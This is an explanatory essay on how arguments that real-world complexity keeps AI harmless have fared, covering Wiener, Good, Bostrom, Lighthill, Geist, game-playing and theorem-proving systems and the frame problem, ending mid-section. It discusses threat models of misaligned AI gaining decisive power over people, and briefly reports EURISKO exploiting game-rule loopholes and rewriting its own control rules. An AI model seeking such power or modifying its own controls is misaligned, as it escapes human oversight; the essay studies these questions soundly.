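# Arguments that real-world complexity would keep AI from being dangerous, 1960–2020, and how they have fared

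## The danger claims and the reply that the world is too complex

Since 1960, some scientists and philosophers have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day escape human control. Between 1960 and 2020, many others argued that the real world is too large, informal, unpredictable or resistant for a machine to master, and some of them concluded that the warnings were unfounded.

The warnings concern strategic danger, meaning an AI system's ability to gain or shift power on a scale that people could not readily resist or reverse. A wrong diagnosis or a crashed car does not count, however serious, because people can notice the failure and guard against the next one. The reply depends on a distinction between closed and open settings. Chess is closed because a short rulebook lists every piece and every legal move. A war or a market is an open world, meaning that nobody can list its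 relevant objects, events and rules in advance.

### The warnings

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had written *Cybernetics*, challenged a common belief about machines in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He said the man in the street believed that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and so must always remain subject to its makers. His counterexample was a checkers program from the computer company IBM. The program gave numerical weights to factors such as pieces won or lost and their mobility, and chose the move with the best total. From time to time it stopped playing, reviewed the record of past games and reset the weights to fit the games that had ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer.

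Wiener feared that such a machine might finish its task long before anyone understood what it was doing, so that criticism would come too late. He also feared badly chosen purposes. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody would buy. A learning machine in charge of a nuclear war could do far worse. Its makers would have to train it on a war game, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the game's rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

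Wiener's warning already treated the world's complexity as part of the danger. He noted that war and business have no complete theory like the one for tic-tac-toe, yet people had always managed to win at them. Admiral Nelson beat the continental navies by judging how inexperienced they were, and a search for perfect play would have led him into long, indecisive fighting. If Wiener was right about this, a machine could prevail in an open world without mastering it, as long as it coped better than its opponents.

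I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked as a statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, went further in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In a passage that Vernor Vinge later quoted in the essay *Technological Singularity*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought human survival depended on building the machine early, but he acknowledged a danger when he wrote that people need never invent anything again "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. He was wrong in thinking the machine more likely than not to arrive before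 2000, but his guess that it would use "vast artificial neural circuitry" has proved much more accurate.

Good's definition grants the machine every ability at the outset, and this is where a skeptic can object that nothing will ever meet it. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave skeptics more to argue with. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, started from the observation that people owe their dominant position to their brains, so that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. A superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all fields, might put people in the gorillas' place. An outline of the book's reasoning, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, sets out these premises:

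- A superintelligence would have the mental and physical means to bring any resource on Earth, people included, under its control.
- Intelligence and final goals vary independently, so a very intelligent system need not have goals that people would approve of. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, had named this the orthogonality thesis.
- Whatever its final goal, such a system would probably seek resources, because resources help with almost any goal. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.

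Bostrom concluded that human extinction would be a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion, if one happened. He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Readers disagreed about how much such domination requires. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant offered the Spanish conquests in America as an example, and others objected that disease and local allies were responsible for much of the Spanish success.

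### Samuel's reply

The earliest reassurance came from Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher behind the checkers program, who answered Wiener in *Science* four months after Wiener's article. A machine is "not a genie" and "does not possess a will", he wrote in the passage collected in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. His reply did not mention the complexity of the world. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

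This argument is about obedience, so if it works, it applies equally to a machine that only plays checkers and one that has mastered everything. But it does not address Wiener's bottle factory, where the machine does exactly what its owner told it to do. It also weakens as machines learn more. Samuel wrote the procedure that adjusted his program's weights, but he did not choose the weights. When most of a system's behavior comes from such a procedure, very little of it is "specified in advance."

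Two decades later, Samuel (1981) returned to the subject in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commenting on a hopeful paper Wiener had written in 1952. At that time Wiener himself took comfort from the machine's "much lower level of organization and complexity" compared with the human organism. Samuel thought Wiener had mistaken the difficult for the impossible, and pointed to chips that would soon hold a million circuit elements per square centimeter. He still judged Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified". A person could therefore expect a great deal from computers and feel safe, but for reasons other than the machines' limits.

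### The argument from complexity

The argument that the world is too complex does draw its comfort from limits. Authors have put it in many ways, but the common form has four steps:

1. The open world has some feature X.
2. Gaining power requires handling X.
3. Machines cannot handle X, or can do so only slowly.
4. So AI is no strategic danger.

X may be the number of possibilities a planner would have to search, common sense that people never write down, manual skill, unforeseen events, or opposition from other people. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a leading critic of AI from the 1960s on, was concerned with the third step of the argument. Edward Geist, a nuclear policy researcher, took the argument through to the fourth step in a 2015 essay.

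The argument depends largely on what "handle" means. The third step is easiest to defend if it means handling X completely, by searching every possibility or foreseeing every event. The second step is believable only in a weaker sense, because the people who have gained power never handled X completely either. An author who uses the strong sense in one step and the weak sense in the other has not connected the two steps. A machine might also get people to handle X for it. If a machine can handle X "only slowly", the delay is valuable but does not by itself make people safe.

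The argument comes in two versions. In the capability version, the world is too complex for machines to become broadly capable, so Good's ultraintelligent machine and Bostrom's superintelligence will never exist. In the power version, such machines might exist, but the world is too complex for even a highly capable machine to turn its ability into power over people. This contradicts the first premise in the outline of Bostrom's case.

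Different evidence bears on the capability version and the power version. A machine that does what an author said no machine could do refutes that part of the capability version. It does not refute the power version, because doing well on a task is not the same as prevailing against people who resist. The power version is also much harder to test, since a proper trial would need a highly capable machine in a real contest with human institutions. It is still debated. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, listed three questions that the book had not settled, including whether a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with human ones) would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

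Discussions of AI risk often conflate the two. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorted the skeptics' objections into six groups. One of these, the technical objections, contains both "Superintelligence is Impossible" and "We can Always just Turn it Off", although someone who believes the first does not need the second. A longer survey by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), also titled *AI Risk Skepticism*, grouped objections by their supposed mistakes, such as treating a distant danger as one that needs no preparation. Both works set out to rebut the skeptics, and a list of errors is a poor guide to which objections support each other.

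Most critics before 1990 argued only about capability. They were answering AI researchers, who promised machines as intelligent as people and said little about danger. Bostrom observed that the field's founders for the most part "did not countenance the possibility that their enterprise might involve risk". The fear of machines was already familiar. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in the business magazine *Fortune*, opened with Frankenstein's monster and the sorcerer's apprentice. But the argument that machines were no threat because of what they could not do mostly came later, from people answering warnings like Bostrom's. An early critic who was wrong about what computers would do may have made no claim about safety.

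### Symbolic AI, learned models and agents

The third step is a claim about machines, which have changed since many of the arguments were made. Many date from the period of symbolic AI, the dominant approach until about 1990, in which programs reason with facts and rules that people have written. Early demonstrations took place in "microworlds" such as that of SHRDLU, a program that answered typed questions and moved blocks with a simulated robot arm. In the 1980s engineers built hundreds of expert systems by questioning specialists and coding their answers by hand in a formal language. According to Bostrom, the small systems were of little use and the large ones were expensive to build, check and keep up to date. Symbolic programs were also brittle, and one slightly wrong assumption could make them produce complete nonsense. The open world is an obvious objection to programs of this kind,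 because people must first write down what the programs need to know about it.

A learned model is a system whose behavior comes from training on data instead of hand-written rules. Most are neural networks, which consist of simple units joined by connections with adjustable numerical weights. During training, a procedure repeatedly measures the error in the network's output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, across a great many examples. Bostrom gave the example of a network that learned from sonar signals to tell submarines, mines and sea life apart more accurately than human experts, without anyone first working out how to define the categories. According to Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, the method took off in 2012, when better hardware made much larger networks practical. Large language models are neural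 networks that learn to predict the next word in a text. Earlier language models did poorly outside the task they were trained for, but Burden and colleagues noted that the newer ones turned out to be surprisingly general. A learned model can acquire X without anyone writing it down if the data contain X in some form and training picks it up, and researchers can test whether this happens.

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, for example by using software tools. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* explained that even to answer a question, such a system may draw up a research plan, carry it out, work around errors and write up the results. Its writer also asked an AI to modify a computer game, and it succeeded on the first try. Agents matter most for the power version because they can act, observe the result and try something else, whereas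 a model that only answers questions affects the world through the people who read the answers. Agents therefore have less need to foresee everything, and Wiener's worry about machines that outpace their supervisors applies to them directly.

### The comfort of the experts in 2009

AI researchers were generally unworried about the dangers of AI well into this century. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz and Sebastian Thrun. One subgroup dealt with long-term fears, another with nearer-term problems such as privacy and malicious use, and a third with ethics and law.

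Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup on long-term fears suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and sharing the reasons for "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". The interim report does not give those reasons. The closest it comes is a remark that AI scientists themselves found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. The panel is therefore good evidence of what leading researchers believed, but it does little to support any particular argument. The panelists still had some concerns, since they also wanted more research on how to verify the behavior of complex systems and minimize surprises.

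Later events suggest that researchers had been reassured largely by the limits of AI at the time. Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, recalled that its members had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings, which came from outside the field, too alarmist. By then a good fraction of researchers had changed their minds, mainly, Selman said, because machine perception had finally started to work. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the study's origins to the panel. Bostrom collected surveys from the same years, in which the median estimate gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2040. The samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative, but they suggest that the field did not generally consider such machines impossible.

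An argument of the four-step form can be judged on whether its premise about machines survived the arrival of learned models and on whether safety ever followed from that premise. People may still be in no danger after the premise fails, if the power version holds. Even a premise that holds for decades gives no protection if a machine can gain power without the ability in question.

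## Combinatorial explosion: too many possibilities to search

The earliest technical reason for thinking the world too complex for machines is combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the number of possible action sequences as a problem gets longer or larger. A program that plans by trying every sequence, with b choices at each of d steps, has b^d sequences to try.

A chess player has about 35 legal moves on an average turn, and a game lasts about 80 turns, counting both players, so there are about 35^80, or 10^123, possible games. The board game Go has about 250 legal moves a turn and lasts about 150 turns, so there are about 250^150, or 10^360, possible games. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

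The number of positions to examine is manageable when a computer looks only a few turns ahead. The table assumes 35 possible moves a turn and a computer that examines 200 million positions a second, about the top speed of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

| Turns ahead | Positions to examine | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | less than 0.01 seconds |
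| 6 | 1.8 billion | 9 seconds |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3 hours |
| 10 | 2.8 quadrillion | 5 months |
| 12 | 3.4 quintillion | 535 years |

A computer a thousand times faster could search just under two turns further in the same time. A technique called alpha-beta pruning saves a great deal of work without losing accuracy by dropping a move as soon as the program finds one reply that makes it worse than an alternative. In the best case, this cuts the 12-turn search from 535 years to about 18 seconds. But search time still grows exponentially with the number of turns, and the end of the game remains far out of reach.

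### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI research, tried to keep the search small by directing it toward the goal. Their General Problem Solver, the subject of *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958), compared the current situation with the goal, picked a difference and looked for an action that would reduce it. If the action was not yet possible, making it possible became a new goal. For example, a traveler in London who wants to be in Paris can reduce the distance by flying, but flights leave from airports, so getting to the airport becomes the next goal.

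Newell and Simon wanted a single program that could solve any problem, "given a suitable description of the problem", as Peter Norvig, a computer scientist who later directed research at Google, put it in *GPS*, a chapter of a programming textbook. Writing that description turned out to be the hard part. Edward Geist (2015) wrote in *Is Artificial Intelligence Really an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that the program could solve logic puzzles and prove theorems in geometry. It did badly on practical problems, most of which were problems "precisely because they were not fully specified". A manager trying to save a failing company, for example, has no list of the possible actions and their effects to give the program. Even with a full description, the program usually failed if its designers had chosen an inefficient one, because it could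 not restate the problem in better terms.

Simon and Newell had predicted that by 1967 a computer would be world chess champion and another would prove an important new theorem. In 1976 Drew McDermott of Yale dismissed their General Problem Solver as "a particularly stupid program for solving puzzles". The program ran into two separate difficulties. Even when a program has a complete description of its problem, the search may be too large to finish. If the description is missing, the program cannot begin to search, and a faster computer does not help.

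### The Lighthill report

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI funding, and it asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading the literature and corresponding with researchers. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he approved in principle of specialized automation and of computer models of the nervous system. He criticized the work that claimed to connect the two, which he called "Building Robots". This work consisted of programs and machines that imitated general human abilities, such as common-sense problem solving, in small play worlds of chessboards and colored blocks.

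Most people in AI admitted to disappointment, and Lighthill singled out one general cause, the failure to recognize the implications of the combinatorial explosion. He described the explosion as an obstacle to any self-organizing system with a large store of knowledge, because the number of ways to combine the store's items grows explosively with its size.

Theorem proving was one of Lighthill's main examples. Mathematical logic supplies procedures that will eventually find a proof of anything that follows from a given set of axioms. In the 1950s and early 1960s, researchers had high hopes of running such procedures on computers. Lighthill reported that the people most involved now said the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". The only methods that worked were heuristics, by which he meant stored human knowledge about the type of problem.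 He counted this as a serious setback for the more ambitious kinds of AI, because the intelligence came from people.

Lighthill made the same complaint about chess. The best programs played at the level of good English county club players, and masters beat them easily. He credited that modest success mostly to the people who had written the formula for judging positions, and noted that nobody then considered learning programs applicable to chess. He found the evidence on general-purpose programs "wholly discouraging". They succeeded only when their programmers had built in a great deal of knowledge about one narrow field. He admired SHRDLU, the program that conversed about blocks, but thought the combinatorial explosion would severely hinder any extension of its methods to a much wider subject.

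Lighthill refused to speculate beyond the year 2000. He was largely right up to that date, since nobody built a general system that learned to use a large store of knowledge. His report still led the British academic establishment to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade. The report dealt only with capability. Some scientists had written to him about machines more intelligent than people by 2000, and he treated their letters as examples of extravagant forecasting, without asking whether such machines would be dangerous.

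John McCarthy, who had given AI its name, answered Lighthill in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning and normally used the word "heuristic" for any device that reduced it. He conceded that some people had briefly hoped for too much from general-purpose heuristics in theorem proving. He also corrected Lighthill on chess. Experiments had shown that when a program made a mistake, it had usually failed to examine the right line of play, so choosing what to examine mattered more than the formula for judging positions. McCarthy expected that programs would need to recognize patterns on the board to play at master level. He later lost the £250 he had bet on programs doing better than the amateur standard by 1978.

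### Intractable in the worst case

Many researchers concluded that programs needed more knowledge. Norvig wrote in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* that researchers in the 1960s had assumed the right search technique would solve all the field's problems. During the 1970s they moved toward the view of Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford that "the power resides in the knowledge".

The next setback came from mathematics in the 1980s, when researchers asked how long a program would need to answer questions from a store of knowledge. *KR & R*, a set of lecture slides (Brachman and Levesque, 2005), gives the example of a small language for writing descriptions. The task is to decide whether one description covers another, as "person with a child" covers "person with a child who is a doctor". The language has only a few ways of combining descriptions, yet it can encode every formula of propositional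 logic. A fast method for comparing descriptions would therefore also quickly decide whether any such formula can be true.

No such method exists unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which it can check a proposed solution that quickly. Nearly all experts believe that the two differ. Every known method for the NP-complete problems, the hardest in NP, takes exponential time in the worst case, so computer scientists call these problems intractable. Brachman and Levesque concluded that even a little expressive power can greatly increase the computation that reasoning requires, but they left open when easy reasoning is good enough.

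### Geist's case against superintelligence

Geist's essay is the clearest attempt to use this history against Bostrom. Geist wrote that the technical hurdles "pose no barrier to the creation of human-level AI" but would probably prevent the sudden emergence of an unstoppable superintelligence.

Geist began with Feigenbaum's discovery that a program's power lies in its knowledge and that almost any method of inference will do. If so, a machine cannot become superintelligent by refining its own methods and would have to acquire more knowledge. But Geist argued that, given the results on intractability, using knowledge takes longer as the amount grows, exponentially so in the worst case, and that more processing power and data must therefore always bring diminishing returns. Bostrom had admitted that a perfect reasoner, one that makes the best possible use of all its information, would need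 more computation than any physical computer could provide. Geist thought Bostrom's imagined machines came uncomfortably close to that ideal, and he concluded that superintelligence was a "practical impossibility". He also doubted that any intellect could skip the slow trial and error of real research.

His main illustration is EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program for discovering new concepts and rules, including rules for discovering rules. Lenat entered it in a war game in which each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of futuristic warships. Lenat, who had never played the game or seen anyone play it, gave EURISKO the rulebook, and the program tested its designs in simulated battles. Experienced players laughed at its fleet at the 1981 national tournament, and then lost to it. EURISKO had found a combination of loopholes that made its defense unbeatable. The organizers changed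 the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a completely different strategy based on attack.

Geist stressed how much help the program had needed. Most of its original ideas were stupid, and it could recognize a pointless one only by testing it exhaustively in simulation, so Lenat had to weed out futile lines of investigation. Lenat divided the credit for the win "about 60/40% Lenat/EURISKO" and added that neither could have won alone. The program could also damage itself by rewriting its own control rules, until Lenat limited its ability to do so.

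The example is less reassuring than Geist thought. A person and a program of the early 1980s together beat every expert in the tournament by exploiting rules that the experts thought they understood. Geist also inferred from the program's self-modification that intelligent machines would probably undergo rapid "goal mutation", perhaps toward something like a drive to survive and reproduce. He used this to object to Bostrom's proposals for keeping AI friendly, and he applied it even to machines below human level. If he was right, machines well short of superintelligence would be harder to control than Bostrom supposed.

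### Hard problems in practice

A worst-case result shows that some instances of a problem take very long to solve, but not how common those instances are. Geist quoted Norvig's remark that no amount of knowledge can solve an intractable problem in the worst case. The remark comes from a chapter on knowledge representation, where Norvig went on to say that the worst case rarely occurs in practice and that by the 1990s the field had come to regard the average case as more important.

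The traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, is a standard example of an intractable problem. *Certification of an Optimal TSP Tour Through 85,900 Cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) nevertheless proved that a particular tour was the shortest possible, although the number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits. The method ruled out enormous groups of tours at once, which worked because real layouts of points have structure that makes most tours obviously bad. Finding a tour within a percent or so of the shortest usually takes far less time.

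Planners can also use a problem's structure. Suppose a task has 20 steps with 10 options at each, which gives 10^20 possible plans. If the task splits into four independent parts of five steps, the planner can solve each part separately and examine only 4 × 10^5, or 400,000, partial plans. McCarthy had listed the ability to divide a problem into weakly connected pieces among the things any solver needs, human or machine. The chapter *Classical Planning* (2010), from Stuart Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, describes planners that use structure to handle problems too large for plain search.

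People rely on the same shortcuts. The answer key to that textbook, *Solution Manual Artificial Intelligence A Modern Approach* (2021), includes the reply that "humans don't solve NP-complete problems either", although they sometimes do well on highly structured instances. Geist also wrote that humans use fallible heuristics because exact solutions would take too long. So intractability cannot explain why machines should stop near the human level. It rules out a perfect planner, whether human or machine, but doesn't show how far an imperfect one could surpass people.

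Learned models weaken the middle of Geist's argument in another way. A symbolic program that reasons exactly may have to combine its facts in exponentially many ways before it can answer. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, and the computation it needs to produce each word grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Geist expected neural networks to face the same trade-off between expressiveness and efficiency as symbolic languages. In a sense they do, but the result is mostly errors instead of longer running times. When a question would need a long exact calculation, a network that answers immediately has to guess. Working through the question in many written steps takes more time but makes the answer more reliable.

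Geist was right that returns diminish. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's prediction error fell in inverse proportion to about the 0.05th power of the computing used to train it. At that rate, halving the error takes roughly a million times as much computing. Developers have still achieved large gains in ability, because a small drop in prediction error can make the difference between failing at a task and doing it. Chess also has steeply diminishing returns, as the table of search times shows, yet machines have been far better at it than any person for about two decades.

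### Learned judgment in place of search

In October 2015, a little over two months after Geist's essay, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, won all five games of a match against the European Go champion, Fan Hui. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. Go has far too many moves for the methods that worked in chess, and nobody had written a good formula for judging its positions. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) reported that AlphaGo had examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

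AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games, but its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules. AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. A search then looks mainly at the moves with high probabilities, and uses the estimate instead of playing on to the end of the game. The program plays against itself, and after each game, training moves the network's probabilities toward the moves the search ranked highest and its estimates toward the actual result. The next search uses the improved network and so finds better moves, which are then used to train the network further.

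AlphaZero's neural network let it play chess well while searching far fewer positions than conventional programs. Deep Blue examined 100 to 200 million positions a second. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported a 1,000-game match in *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play*. Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined about 60 million positions a second, and AlphaZero examined about 60,000. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. The network in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, by Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), did no search at all. It chose each move from its own evaluation of the options and reached a grandmaster's rating in fast online games against people.

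Lighthill had credited the success of chess programs to the human skill built into their formulas. That explanation does not apply to AlphaZero, which learned from games against itself. The claim that power resides in knowledge holds up better, since AlphaZero's advantage over Stockfish was its better knowledge of which moves were worth examining. But nobody had to supply that knowledge, which removes the bottleneck Geist had in mind.

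Part of the search now happens during training. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself, and the network without search learned from positions that Stockfish had already analyzed. Developers do this computation once and can use the result in every later game, but only where practice takes few resources and the rules are exact. Real wars cannot be repeated millions of times for training, and Wiener's worry about training on a war game with the wrong rules still applies. The second difficulty of the General Problem Solver also remains, since a chess program has a complete description of its problem.

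### Theorem proving since Lighthill

Mathematics is a harder test of search than chess. A step in a proof can introduce any expression, such as a new auxiliary function or intermediate claim, so b has no upper limit. Lighthill thought the explosion had caused the most disappointment in theorem proving.

Old-fashioned search had some success. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, after about eight days of computing. But such results were rare and came from narrow areas where a proof needs only a few kinds of step. Newer systems use a language model to propose promising steps and a proof checker, such as Lean, to reject invalid ones. The model then trains on the successful proofs, much as AlphaZero trained on its games. Google DeepMind used this approach in AlphaProof. In 2024 AlphaProof and a geometry program together scored 28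 of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one point short of a gold medal.

Two years later AI went beyond student competition problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had used the company's AI, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof, which ran to 17 million lines of Lean, on November 20, 2026. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026). Michael Rubinstein confirmed a shorter version of 76,000 lines in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). If each line of the shorter version had offered only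 two options, the number of candidates in a blind search would have had more than 22,000 digits.

The combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described has not kept machines from proving difficult theorems. His other complaint, that the intelligence was really human, is a question of degree. Lenat took 60 percent of the credit for EURISKO, and by November 2026 the human share had shrunk a great deal. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). In the same month the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find the network of least total weight connecting a set of points. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas entirely, and that their own part was to verify,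 simplify and clarify, according to Scott Aaronson in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

These systems still search, sometimes on a huge scale. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours, or up to a century of working time for a single agent, on a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. This dispute makes the result weaker evidence that the agents found the approach themselves. But even in a century, an agent could check only a negligible fraction of the possible proofs, so judgment about where to look must have eliminated nearly all of them.

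Mathematics is also unusually favorable to machines. The statement of a theorem specifies the problem completely, a checker can verify an answer with little computation, and nobody is trying to make the proof fail. The proofs of 2026 therefore refute the claim that the number of possibilities puts deep reasoning beyond machines, but they don't show how well the same systems would plan a military campaign. For loosely specified problems, the better evidence is that people now give language models requests in ordinary words, like the writer who asked an AI to modify a computer game. The model uses what it has learned about similar requests to fill in what the user leaves out. It may still fill the gaps in a way the user would not have wanted, which was the problem with Wiener's bottle factory.

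### Perfect plans and better plans

Exact planning remains out of reach. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein (1981), in *Computing a Perfect Strategy for n × n Chess Requires Time Exponential in n*, proved that no program can play perfectly on boards of every size without its running time growing exponentially. Their proof does not depend on whether P equals NP, and it covers AlphaZero along with everything that anyone may build later. AI has even helped to establish limits of this kind. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. They show that the permanent of a matrix, a sum over every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, has no formula whose number of additions and multiplications grows only as a fixed power of the matrix's size. [Aaronson's post of that month describes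 both proofs.]

A planner that cannot be perfect has weaknesses that an opponent can sometimes find. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program played ordinary Go badly, but it won more than 97 percent of its games by luring KataGo into blunders. Human experts learned the trick and used it to win without a computer's help. But the researchers had trained their program against a copy of KataGo that did not adapt. People facing a new and more capable planner might have no such copy to practice on, and no second chance to use what they learned.

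Prediction may limit planners more than search does. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, who argued in 2016 that uncertainty accumulates quickly as a forecaster looks further ahead. In his view, more computing power does not help beyond some point, and "reducing model uncertainty requires exponentially greater computation". If so, a much more intelligent planner might predict the course of a war or a market only slightly further ahead than a good human planner could. How much that advantage helps depends on the contest. It does not help in tic-tac-toe, where any competent player can force a draw, but in chess slightly better judgment on every move is usually enough to win. Like Nelson in Wiener's example, an AI system that planned better than its human opponents could beat them without finding the best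 plan.

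## The frame problem: knowing what matters and what stays the same

Before a planner can compare plans, it has to predict what each action would change and what it would leave the same. Researchers found this surprisingly hard to express in logic. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the difficulty in 1969 and named it the frame problem.

The term "frame problem" now covers two problems. In logic, it is the problem of how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact. Philosophers borrowed the name for the question of how a mind finds what is relevant without checking everything. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, called the original "a technical annoyance" and considered the philosophers' objections to computational theories of mind only superficially related to it. Only the question about relevance could support a general claim about what machines cannot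 do, but the logical problem shows why people came to think relevance was so hard.

### Stating what stays the same

Suppose a program stores two facts, that block A is red and that it is on the table. It also has two rules: painting a block gives it the new color, and moving a block puts it in the new place. Given a plan to paint A blue and then move it to the shelf, the program can prove that A ends up on the shelf. It cannot prove that A ends up blue, because it has no rule that moving a block leaves its color unchanged.

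The obvious remedy is to add rules, known as frame axioms, that specify what each action leaves unchanged. For example, moving a block does not change its color, and painting a block does not change its location. A single rule that blue things stay blue would be false, since someone may paint them red, so each action needs a separate axiom for every property it does not change. With m actions and n properties, there are m × n pairings of an action with a property, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* points out that nearly all of them need a frame axiom, because most actions leave most properties alone. A program with 100 actions and 1,000 properties, in which each action changes five properties, needs 99,500 frame axioms. This growth is far milder than a combinatorial explosion, but somebody has to think of every axiom, and the program has to reason with all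 of them.

McCarthy and Hayes ran into the problem while trying to prove that a person who looks up a number in the telephone book and dials it will get into conversation. They had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. They also noticed that the plan could fail because the page was missing, the telephone company had printed the wrong number, or the other person had suddenly fallen ill, and they could always think of more exceptions. They suggested, very tentatively, that a program should reason about what normally happens and make an exception only when it knows of one.

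### The Yale shooting problem

Ordinary logic cannot express a default rule, whose conclusions must be withdrawn when new facts contradict them, because adding a fact to a logical theory never removes a conclusion. Around 1980 several researchers devised logics in which new facts could remove conclusions. Raymond Reiter proposed that a fact continues to hold after an action if it is consistent to assume that it does. McCarthy later proposed treating each change as an "abnormality" and accepting only those histories whose abnormalities cannot be reduced any further.

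Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this approach on a very small example, which became known as the Yale shooting problem after their university. A person is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots the person. The rules state that loading a gun makes it loaded and that shooting someone with a loaded gun kills them, which counts as an abnormality because it ends the fact that the person is alive. No rule gives waiting any effect. Anyone reading this expects the person to die, but the logic allows two histories:

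| Event | Expected history | Unexpected history |
|---|---|---|
| Load | The gun becomes loaded | The gun becomes loaded |
| Wait | The gun stays loaded | The gun becomes unloaded |
| Shoot | The person dies | The person survives |
| Only abnormality | Shooting ends the person's life | Waiting unloads the gun |

Each history contains one abnormality, the fewest the rules allow. So the logic accepts both, and a program that uses it can conclude only what is true in both. It can't determine whether the victim lives or dies.

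Hanks and McDermott found the same failure in two other logics of default reasoning. They considered fixing it by choosing histories in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, which selects the expected history because the shot comes after the wait. But if several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded, and the fix would give the wrong answer. They complained that researchers had to decide on other grounds which conclusions were right and then look for an axiom to produce them. They published a revised version of the paper in a journal as *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987).

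### Reiter's shorter list

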